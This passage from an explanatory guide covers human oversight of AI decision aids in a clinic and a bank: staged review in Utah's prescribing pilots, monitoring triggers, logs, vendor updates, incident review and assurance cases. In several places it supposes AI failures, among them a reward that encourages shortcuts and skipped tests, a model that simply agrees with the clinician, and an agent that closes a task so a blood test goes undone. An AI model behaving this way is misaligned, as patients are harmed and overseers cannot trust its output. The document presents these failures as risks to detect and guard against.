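Reviewers who rarely make judgements without AI may become worse at spotting bad ones. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers that had introduced such a tool. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before the centers adopted the tool and in 22.4% afterwards.

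The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to them at random, so something else may have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. They also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they notice its errors. Even so, a fall of about a fifth within months is a good reason to test for the effect elsewhere. If the reviewer in the earlier example caught 45% of harmful recommendations instead of 60%, the number missed would rise from 12 to between 16 and 17.

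Hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement (Diaz, 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). The simplest safeguard is regular practice without the system, for example on one shift in ten at the clinic or one application in ten at the bank. The results would also show what staff can do by themselves, which the bank needs to know in case the assistant fails. New staff may need to work without it for longer, because a junior officer who has only edited drafts has no earlier skill to preserve.

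### Utah's staged reviews

Two pilots in Utah are public examples of starting with full human review and then reducing it. They run under a state program that can set aside certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. In both, the AI eventually acts without approval, at level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, so it has more autonomy than the invented systems.

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026 and gives adults their first prescription for acne treatment. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and it does not treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

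1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that this stage covers 500 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) has it end at the 500th.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

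If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such prescriptions. This is weak evidence of safety, because an AI that wrote a harmful prescription for one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of writing none for the first 100. If physicians notice only 60% of harmful prescriptions, the bound rises to 5%.

The earlier pilot has run since January 2026 and lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Its stages are longer, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

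| | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each one first | 100 patients | 250 patients |
| Upper bound if that stage is clean | 3% | 1.2% |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | The next 400 or 500 patients | The next 1,000 patients |
| Upper bound if both stages are clean | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.24% |
| Later review | A weekly sample | 5–10% each month |

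The shorter review for new prescriptions is defensible, even though no doctor has already chosen a drug, because the likely harms are smaller. A wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin, whereas Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines includes blood thinners and heart drugs.

For the same reason, 250 patients may be too few for the renewal pilot. The list covers at least nine classes of medicine. If the patients were spread evenly over nine, each class would have about 28, and a clean record would leave a bound of about 11% for blood thinners. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), both later descriptions, put the requirement at 250 renewals in each class. That would be much stronger, since the 1.2% bound would then apply to every class.

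#### What the renewal pilot has found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. So for every 100 requests, physicians rejected between six and seven renewals that the AI would have issued.

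A disagreement is not necessarily an error by the AI. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The company scores each disagreement for risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that, about three months into the pilot, the company had reported none rated above "minor-to-moderate". Nolla Health will need a similar method. It says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, and at 96% they would dispute about four of the first 100.

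The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to work independently. The automation-bias trials support this objection, because a physician who reads the AI's decision first may agree too readily. Doctronic's own physicians also reviewed the cases, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The figures would be more convincing if outside physicians had decided each case before seeing the AI's answer.

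The physicians' review also depends on what information they could see. The AI reads a photograph of the medicine's label, checks a prescription database and questions the patient. A reviewer with only that information could not notice an abnormal kidney test that the patient had forgotten. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing record. The state's slides list improved record requirements among later changes to the pilot.

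Patients had made 2,317 requests by the end of September, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data that Utah journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic reported. The company says there have been no adverse events. Even if the company had followed up 600 patients and found none, that would only rule out a rate above about 1 in 200.

#### Who can stop a pilot

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the renewal pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The state refused, saying that physicians were still approving every renewal. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), notes that the board's role is only advisory. The board therefore had the expertise and independence for effective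 challenge but lacked the standing to change anything. The state's AI office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that such pilots make human review occasional instead of continuous. This is true, and a sample can easily miss rare errors. If three of 1,000 renewals were harmful, a 5% sample would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. But continuous review by people who miss four errors in ten also gives limited protection. It seems reasonable to reduce review in stages if each step depends on results. The renewal agreement lists what the company must measure, such as physicians' agreement and how often pharmacists refer a case to a physician, but sets no passing score for any of these measures. The state says the AI must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage, which leaves the threshold open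 to argument.

### An arrangement for the clinic and the bank

The two invented systems could divide the work as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Diagnostic aid | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | The clinician examines the patient and, for chest pain, records a next step before seeing the advice | The officer records a provisional grade and reasons before opening the draft |
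| Second person | A physician independently assesses any chest-pain patient before discharge | A senior officer rechecks drafts whose grade the first officer changed |
| Monthly sample | 50 discharges, mostly chest pain | 50 drafts before payment, mostly large loans and firms with little cash |
| Planted errors | 50 a year, in simulated patients | 50 a year, in live drafts, with payment blocked |
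| Practice without AI | One shift in ten | One application in ten |
| Power to suspend use | The medical director, or the head of the validation team | The head of model risk, who does not report to the lending team |

The clinic may not have a second physician on every shift. It could arrange a video call with a hospital, or limit the aid to hours when two physicians are present. If it can do neither, it should leave chest pain out of the intended use, because a single reviewer with a 60% catch rate would miss too many dangerous errors.

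Either organization could relax these checks in stages, as Utah does, but it should set the passing scores first and count the cases that matter. For the clinic, a clean record over 100 patients would not justify dropping the second physician, because only about two of those patients would have had heart attacks.

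## Monitoring after release

Validation results apply to one version of a system, used by particular staff on cases from one period. All of these can change after release. The vendor may update the model, a recession may alter the mix of loan applicants, and staff who checked every draft in the first month may skim them by the sixth. Monitoring means collecting enough evidence during use to notice such changes, and deciding beforehand how to respond.

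*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between the developer, which tracks changes in the model's performance and the system's stability, and the organization using the product, which checks that it is safe in daily work. Only the developer can see results from many customers, but it depends on each clinic to find out what happened to that clinic's patients.

The first year after release needs the closest attention. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorization. That share may be somewhat inflated, because the newest devices had not been authorized long enough to have a later recall.

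### What to log

A log should let an investigator reconstruct a single recommendation months later. PACS-AI, a platform for running AI on medical images, records the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's response for every result, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). A reasoning model's log also needs to include its instructions and any retrieved documents, because these affect its answers.

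| Entry | Diagnostic aid | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Findings and results available at that moment | Application, accounts and bank statements as submitted |
| Setup | Model version, instructions, guidelines retrieved | Model version, instructions, lending policy retrieved |
| Output | Diagnosis, next step, stated confidence | Draft, risk grade, cited documents |
| Machine checks | Rules that blocked or flagged the advice | Figures that failed recalculation |
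| Person | Role, provisional next step, final decision, reason for any override | Provisional grade, edits, final decision |
| Outcome | Hospital's diagnosis, return visits, follow-up call | Missed payments, default |

The software should save the input as it stood when the model answered. Otherwise the model will appear to have missed a troponin result that arrived an hour later.

Clinicians should record their provisional step where the aid cannot read it, because an aid that reads the clinician's opinion may simply agree with it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which a model and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. The model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

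Logs also show whether staff are using a product outside its intended use. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system whose staff could write their own tasks for a tool that searches patient records. They ran 752 tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two tasks had completed central review for use across the system. The study still advises against restricting who may write tasks, because restrictions led staff to develop them in personal documents that nobody oversaw. It recommends logging everything and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it.

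That policy suits chart searches better than diagnosis. The clinic could let staff phrase their questions freely, but search the log each month for questions about children, pregnant patients and others the intended-use statement excludes.

### What to measure and when to stop

*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that a monitoring plan state what to measure, how often, who is responsible, and which results call for investigation, rollback or withdrawal. The thresholds below are illustrative. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that researchers have yet to establish which measures should trigger action.

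| Measure | Trigger for the aid | Trigger for the assistant | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides, monthly | 19 or more, or two or fewer | Share of changed grades doubles or halves | Investigate within a week |
| Deferrals and requests for evidence, monthly | Share doubles or halves | Share doubles or halves | Check for missing inputs or a changed model |
| Confirmed serious errors | One proposed discharge of a patient with a dangerous condition | One omitted fact that would have changed the decision | Review the same day |
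| Repeated serious errors | Two in three months | Three in three months | Suspend for that type of case |
| Planted errors, yearly | Reviewers catch fewer than 30 of 50 | Reviewers catch fewer than 30 of 50 | Add a second reviewer or narrow the use |
| Results by subgroup, quarterly | Gap by age, sex, language or complaint that chance is unlikely to explain | The same by industry, firm size or neighborhood | Investigate, and exclude the group if necessary |
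| Model version | Differs from the approved one | Differs from the approved one | Suspend until retested |

The limits on overrides come from a simple calculation. The clinic sees about 1,000 patients a year with chest or abdominal pain, or 83 a month. If clinicians normally override 12% of recommendations, they override about 10 a month, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{83 \times 0.12 \times 0.88} \approx 3.$$

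A count of 19 is three standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would produce one that high in fewer than 1% of months. If the override rate doubled to 24%, the count would reach 19 in nearly two-thirds of months. If the rate rose only to 18%, the count would reach 19 in about one month in six. A single clinic can therefore detect a large change quickly but may take half a year to detect a moderate one.

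Too few overrides can be as worrying as too many, because staff may have stopped checking the model. The model may instead have improved, but that is the less likely explanation if reviewers are also catching fewer planted errors.

A decline in the aid's accuracy for one group takes longer to detect. If 10% of the clinic's patients need an interpreter and the aid's error rate for them doubles from 5% to 10%, its overall error rate rises only to 5.5%. The clinic sees about eight such patients a month, so it needs to combine results from several quarters or pool its results with other clinics.

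Suspending a system should be easier than restarting it. The senior clinician on duty could switch off the aid for the rest of a shift without asking anyone. Only the medical director or the head of the validation team could suspend it for longer or allow it back into use. At the bank, any officer could set aside a draft, and the head of model risk could suspend the assistant. The plan should name deputies, since someone may discover an error on a weekend.

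### Whether hospitals keep clinicians involved after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after release. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance. Yesil does not name the review or explain how the reviewers chose the studies, which makes the finding hard to assess.

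The evidence does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight ends when the software goes live, because studies may omit oversight that hospitals carried out. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch, and a separate quality department may run the monitoring. Suppose half of all deployments had formal oversight and one in ten papers about those deployments mentioned it. Each paper would then have a 5% chance of reporting oversight, and there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 did.

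Even if such a mechanism was always absent when a study didn't mention it, 12 studies would be a small sample. If they were a random sample of deployments, up to 22% of all deployments could still have one.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US survey monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those did not check continuously for changes in performance, and a large minority of the hospitals surveyed had no monitoring at all. This result does not contradict the review, because a hospital can monitor software without giving clinicians a formal part in the work.

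Hospitals therefore can't learn from those 12 studies how to organize oversight, and a buyer can't treat a published deployment as evidence that someone was watching for errors. Research on decision support has a similar gap. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, only four reported how often staff overrode alerts, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%. Many of the others could not have, because 76% of the studies used past data. The clinic has little outside evidence of what override rate is normal, so it should compare its rate with its own earlier ones.

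### Outcomes that arrive late or mislead

The clinic should continue the follow-up calls it made during validation, because a patient it wrongly sends home may go to another hospital, and complaints will come mainly from patients who are well enough to make them. It can phone every discharged chest-pain patient after a week and ask the local hospital for the diagnoses of patients the clinic transferred there.

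A loan may take a year or more to default, so the bank also needs earlier signals.

| Early signal | When it arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person's provisional judgement differs from the advice | Minutes | Either may be right |
| An officer's visit contradicts the draft | Days | Officers visit only some firms |
| A patient returns or enters hospital | Days | The patient may go elsewhere |
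| The hospital's diagnosis after a transfer | Days | It reveals nothing about patients sent home |
| A firm misses a payment | Months | A recession affects well-assessed loans too |

The bank should compare loans of the same age. Suppose borrowers had missed a payment within six months on nine of last year's 300 loans and 18 of this year's 300. Chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the result justifies a closer look but not suspending the assistant. Officers assess about one in ten applications without AI. If the bank selects these at random, they can help separate the assistant's effect from the economy's. If missed payments doubled in both groups, the economy is the more likely cause.

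#### When advice changes the outcome

People act on advice, and their actions can make correct advice look wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly gives each of 100 firms a 20% chance of default. Loan officers respond by lending less to 80 of them, which cuts those firms' chance of default to 10%. The bank then sees 12 defaults (eight among the 80 firms and four among the other 20) instead of the 20 predicted, so the assistant seems to have overstated the risk.

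If the bank adjusts the assistant's estimates down to 12%, officers may stop taking precautions, in which case about 20 of the next 100 such firms would default. To avoid this, the bank should log the loan terms and analyze firms with and without precautions separately. The 20 firms without precautions had the expected 20% default rate, although officers may have left them alone because they looked safer.

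The aid has the same problem. If it correctly proposes a transfer and the hospital treats the patient before a full heart attack develops, the final record may make the transfer look unnecessary. Reviewers should judge the advice by what the hospital found when the patient arrived, such as a narrowed artery, and by the information available to the aid when it gave the advice.

### When the vendor replaces the model

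A new version may be better on average and still make errors that the old one did not, so validation of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also lists altered data feeds, new equipment, changes in the patient population and redesigned workflows as reasons to reassess a system. New instructions or a new document library are further reasons to reassess a reasoning model.

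The clinic can retest with the private set of past cases from its validation:

1. Keep the old version in use, and run both versions five times on every case with the instructions that staff will use.
2. List every case where the versions differ in their proposed action. Also compare the old version with itself, to see how many answers change by chance.
3. Have specialists judge the changed answers without knowing which version wrote each one.
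4. Apply the original limits on failures, and read every new dangerous error even if the total is within the limit.
5. Recheck the confidence figures. A deferral threshold fitted to the old version may be wrong for the new one.
6. Run the new version silently on live cases, then release it to a few staff.
7. Keep the old model, instructions and document library ready for at least a month, and return to them if a trigger in the monitoring plan is reached.

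Suppose the comparison on 300 ordinary visits gives these results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 258 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 12 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the new version gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right. Specialists might find that ten of these errors are needless blood tests and two are discharges of patients who needed a scan. The clinic should not accept those two discharges just because overall accuracy improved.

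The remaining errors may also fall on cases that clinicians find hard. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and suggest tracking how often the clinician and model are both wrong. In their worked example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Measuring this takes many cases. Under their strict test, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A single clinic could use the measure as a warning, but would have to pool cases to set a firm limit.

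Vendors do not always announce changes to a model, so the clinic can run the same 20 cases every night and compare the answers with their usual variation. If several answers shift suddenly, the clinic has reason to ask the vendor what changed. The contract should require notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available. Without the old version, the clinic's only fallback is to work without the aid, so staff need to be able to do that.

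#### FDA's predetermined change control plans

The vendor of a regulated device can ask FDA to authorize certain future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the vendor will develop and validate them, and assesses their effects. Once FDA has authorized the plan as part of the device's clearance or approval, the vendor can make the covered changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need one.

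The vendor could plan to recalibrate the aid's confidence figures, checking each update against a fixed test set and a limit on missed emergencies. Replacing the underlying reasoning model would be harder to plan for, because the vendor would have to describe the change in advance and may not know how the next version will differ if it licenses the model from another developer. The vendor should ask FDA before relying on a plan for such a replacement.

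Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices are not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research covering 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Even when a vendor has a plan, the clinic should retest updates itself, because FDA's agreement with the vendor does not show how an update performs on the clinic's patients.

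### Reviewing and reporting incidents

Monthly counts can show that something is wrong, but staff can seldom tell from them why. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting for AI the conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning personal blame. The clinician who notices a problem records the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and what staff did. Investigators add the model version and logs. The review ends with a corrective action, a named owner and a deadline. If logs are missing, reviewers record that as a fault to correct.

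One illustrative case concerns methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can be dangerous if taken daily. Mui and colleagues would classify the event in four parts:

- **Trigger:** the medication history was incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere indicated daily use.
- **Mechanism:** the AI accepted the bottle's instructions.
- **Effect on care:** it recommended a dangerous refill.
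- **Corrective action:** the hospital adds a fixed rule that checks the frequency, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills.

Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five such cases. This is only weak evidence that the method is reliable, because both reviewers co-wrote the framework and the cases were illustrations. The bank could still use the same form for a draft that omitted a breached covenant. Both organizations should add each confirmed incident to their fixed test set so that they notice if a later version repeats the error.

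Reporting problems outside the organization helps others that use the same product. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors and near misses involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports if they identify a safety risk. Hospitals must still make any reports that state or federal rules require.

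ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is too small to estimate national rates, but the share who were unsure suggests that many organizations lack the logs needed to identify errors. Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how many times staff used the product.

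### When many organizations rely on one model

If hundreds of clinics use the same model, a faulty update can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of 200 clinics has a 2% chance of receiving a bad update in a given year. With independent models, about four clinics would receive one in an average year, and almost never more than a dozen. With a shared model, all 200 would receive one in 2% of years, and none would in the rest. The average is the same, but in a bad year neighboring clinics and hospitals could not take over the work.

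If one bank's AI model overstates the risk of lending to restaurants, a financially sound restaurant can apply to another bank, but if every local bank uses the same model, they may all refuse it. The banks' repayment records would not reveal the mistake, because they cover only approved loans.

Financial regulators are already concerned about dependence on outside technology. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters in October that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The sources mainly feared cyberattacks and rogue AI agents, but also said banks may need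 to pay more attention to their dependence on outside providers. Dependence on a shared lending model could cause harm more slowly, since the model's errors could build up for months before loans began to default.

Using a different vendor helps only partly. Two products may run on the same model, and Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. But customers who share a model can all learn from one clinic's incident report, and pooling their results can reveal rare errors sooner. For this to work, customers need to know which model and version they are using, and the vendor has to pass on warnings promptly.

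The clinic and the bank should each ask their vendor which underlying model the product uses, and check whether their backup uses the same one. They should also practice working a full day without the product or the backup. The clinic would need enough clinicians on duty to assess every patient with chest pain, and the bank would need enough officers who can still write a risk assessment from the accounts.

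## Writing the assurance case and assigning responsibility

Once the clinic has test results, a review arrangement and a monitoring plan, someone has to decide whether together they justify using the aid. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that other people can check it. When the subject is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a UK charity, as saying that the main benefit of writing the case down is to expose unstated assumptions and judgements about risk.

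### How to build an assurance case

The top claim comes from the intended-use statement. For the clinic, it might be that licensed clinicians can use this version of the aid at acceptable risk for adults with chest or abdominal pain, provided that a second physician assesses every chest-pain patient before discharge. Sub-claims divide the top claim into testable parts, each of which needs evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together support the top claim.

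Suppose a sub-claim is that the aid rarely proposes discharge in an emergency, and the evidence is a test on 630 past emergencies in which it failed twice. The argument connecting them is that the clinic's future emergencies will resemble those 630. Authors can easily omit this argument, and it is the weakest step in this example.

A defeater is a reason that a step might fail. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, sort defeaters by what they attack.

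| What the defeater attacks | Example for the diagnostic aid |
|---|---|
| The claim | The aid sent home a simulated patient with a ruptured artery |
| The evidence | The vendor had trained the model on some of the 630 cases |
| The step from evidence to claim | The 630 patients came from hospitals, where people arrive sicker |

The authors of the case should answer each defeater or record that it remains open.

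Assurance cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases. Researchers at the University of York later developed Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims, arguments and evidence as linked boxes.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. A clinic that buys a finished product can't produce evidence for the data and training stages, and neither can a vendor that licenses its model from another company.

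The National Health Service in England has two standards for clinical software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use their products. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinician responsible for clinical safety. This division suits the invented aid because the vendor can supply a safety case for the product and the clinic can add one for its own staff and patients.

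### A short case for the diagnostic aid

The hazard is that a patient with an emergency goes home because the aid proposed discharge. Suppose the clinic has carried out the validation and review plans described earlier and got the results below, which are invented. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from direct tests on enough relevant cases, and "weak" if it is indirect or comes from too few cases.

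| Claim | Evidence | Strength | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software blocks a discharge proposal while a troponin result is pending | Tests of every result status the record system uses | Strong | A nurse records the test on paper |
| The aid proposes discharge in at most 1% of past emergencies | Two failures in 630 cases from several clinics | Strong | Some cases were in the training data |
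| It does as well on this clinic's emergencies | Three months of silent running, with five heart attacks and no misses | Weak | Local patients arrive earlier, before blood markers rise |
| The treating clinician notices a wrong discharge proposal | 30 of 50 planted errors caught | Weak | Staff are more careful with simulated patients |
| The second physician judges independently | A written procedure | None | The physician reads the first decision before examining the patient |
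| Training did not reward haste | The vendor has not disclosed the reward | None | The aid takes shortcuts on cases that nobody tested |
| Fewer emergencies go undetected with the aid than without it | No trial yet | None | Clinicians ignore correct advice or follow wrong advice |

The clinic can now estimate the remaining risk. It sees about 20 heart attacks a year. Suppose the aid wrongly proposes discharge for 1% of them, the treating clinician catches 60% of those errors, and the second physician catches 60% of the rest. The expected number of patients who go home on the aid's wrong advice is

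$$20 \times 0.01 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.032 \text{ a year},$$

or one in about 31 years. This depends heavily on the claims with weak or no evidence. If the aid misses 5% of local heart attacks, and the second physician catches only a quarter of the remaining errors because of the first decision, the result is

$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3 \text{ a year},$$

or about one every three years. The clinic can't rule this out from its own data, since five heart attacks without a miss exclude only a local miss rate above about 45%.

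The evidence could justify a limited first use with both physicians present, but not advertising the aid as an improvement in care. The clinic should first resolve the question about the second physician, because it can check the order of the log entries within a week. It can't fill the gap in the evidence about the reward, so the case should list untested shortcuts as an open risk. The medical director should sign for the remaining risk by name, and the approval should expire after a year, or sooner if the vendor changes the model.

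### The loan assistant's case

The bank's assurance case needs to cover two hazards. In the first, a draft leaves out a fact that would have changed the decision, and the bank lends to a firm that cannot repay. In the second, the bank refuses to lend to a sound firm because of an error or an unfair rating.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure in the draft matches the applicant's documents | A program recalculates each one | Strong |
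| The draft omits a decisive fact in fewer than 1% of files that contain one | 300 such files with no failures | Strong for past files |
| Officers notice omissions | 50 planted errors a year | Weak until the first year ends |
| The risk grade predicts default | Missed payments at six months | Weak |
| Sound firms do not lose loans because of the assistant | Changed-name tests, and estimates for declined firms | Weak |
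| The reasons in refusal notices are the real ones | Tests that change the stated facts, on a sample | Weak |

The bank's errors are easier to correct than the clinic's, so the bank can begin with more gaps in its assurance case and add repayment results as they arrive. It will notice when it loses money on a bad loan. A wrong refusal harms the applicant instead, and neither side is likely to discover the mistake, so the bank has less reason to examine this hazard closely. Someone outside the lending team should therefore write the part of the case that covers wrong refusals.

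### The autonomy safety case

Both cases above cover systems that only advise. For systems that act, Liu and Liu propose two documents in their *Journal of Medical Internet Research* article. An *automation scope of practice* records what the system may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital lists the procedures that a new surgeon may perform. An *autonomy safety case* links each permission to evidence from the specific deployment and to the risks that remain. If the conditions supporting a permission no longer hold, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action.

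*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes one way to set the scope. A hospital divides its work into tasks and assigns each a tier based on clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement of the situation. It then checks for reasons to require closer review, such as irreversible harm or conflicting evidence, and decides who may act on the output. In the invented clinic, summarizing a history would be in a low-risk assistive tier, while a physician would still decide whether to discharge a patient with chest pain.

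Liu and Liu (2026) give more detail about reducing authority in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a separate proposal for systems that manage a patient over weeks. Their example is a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is traveling when a test is due. The AI agent reschedules the test, correctly reports that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task removes the only reminder, so nobody may notice that the test never took place.

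The proposed remedy is a list of unfinished obligations, each with a deadline and an owner. Software outside the agent checks the list. If the deadline approaches and nobody has confirmed the test, the software automatically stops the agent from postponing the test again or changing the dose. The agent may still contact the patient and make recommendations.

The table applies their conditions to the clinic, supposing that the aid's vendor wants permission for it to order repeat troponin tests by itself.

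| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The clinic has not shown that staff can interrupt the aid and take over safely | Withhold the permission |
| The aid places more orders than staff can supervise | Allow fewer kinds of order, or add staff |
| A result is nearly due and no clinician has accepted responsibility for it | Let the aid recommend tests but not order them |
| The patient deteriorates | Start urgent care without waiting for a review of the aid |
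| Late results become more common across many patients | Restrict or suspend ordering, even before anyone knows the cause |
| The problem appears to have passed | Restore the permission only when a named person approves it, for a set scope and period |

A clinician would count as having taken over only if they had understood what the aid had done and accepted responsibility for what remained, so acknowledging an alert would not be enough.

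Liu and Liu describe this framework as conceptual and untested, and say it may add little when a task is limited and ends with a clinician's review, as the aid's does now. Too many interruptions could also teach staff to approve requests by habit. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues instead for letting AI decide some cases alone. The two positions are compatible if the AI's permission to decide alone depends on evidence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association's framework also ties permission to evidence.

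### Who can answer for what

A sub-claim needs an owner who can obtain the evidence for it. The five parties know different things.

| Party | Knows or controls | Usually cannot see | Can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, reward, known faults | Local patients, borrowers and outcomes | An accurate account of training, and notice of changes |
| Product vendor | Instructions, document search, fixed rules, complaints from customers | The reward, if it licenses the model | Fitness for the stated use, and tests of each version |
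| Clinic or bank | Staffing, local cases, outcomes | The reward, and failures at other customers | The choice of product, limits on use, review and monitoring |
| Clinician or credit officer | The patient or business owner in person | Error rates and patterns across cases | Examining the case and using their own judgement |
| Regulator | Confidential submissions, and reports from many organizations | Daily use | Checking the evidence the law requires, and acting on reports |

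Suppose the developer's reward deducted points for each question, so the aid tends to skip a second troponin test. The developer knows about the deduction but never hears about the patients. Over two years, the clinic sees three patients return with heart attacks, which is too few to show a pattern, and it has no reason to suspect the reward. The clinician who discharged the third patient faces the complaint, despite knowing the least about the model.

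More disclosure by developers would help but would not supply all the missing evidence. Ding and colleagues report unusually full evidence for SafeMed-R1, including deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers and a comparison with junior doctors on 30 written medication cases. None of it comes from patients in care, because a developer can't collect that evidence alone.

A contract could require the developer to show the reward in confidence to an independent assessor, who would also receive outcomes pooled from many clinics and could check them for the faults one would expect from that reward. For agents that manage care over time, Liu and Liu propose that developers supply evidence about each model version while the health system owns and maintains the safety case. The clinic should follow the same rule and refuse to sign for any claim whose evidence only the vendor has seen.

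*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly allocate accountability when an AI-supported action contributes to harm. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the American Medical Association published a proposed division of responsibility in October 2026. Professional bodies can influence practice through such proposals, but they cannot bind vendors.

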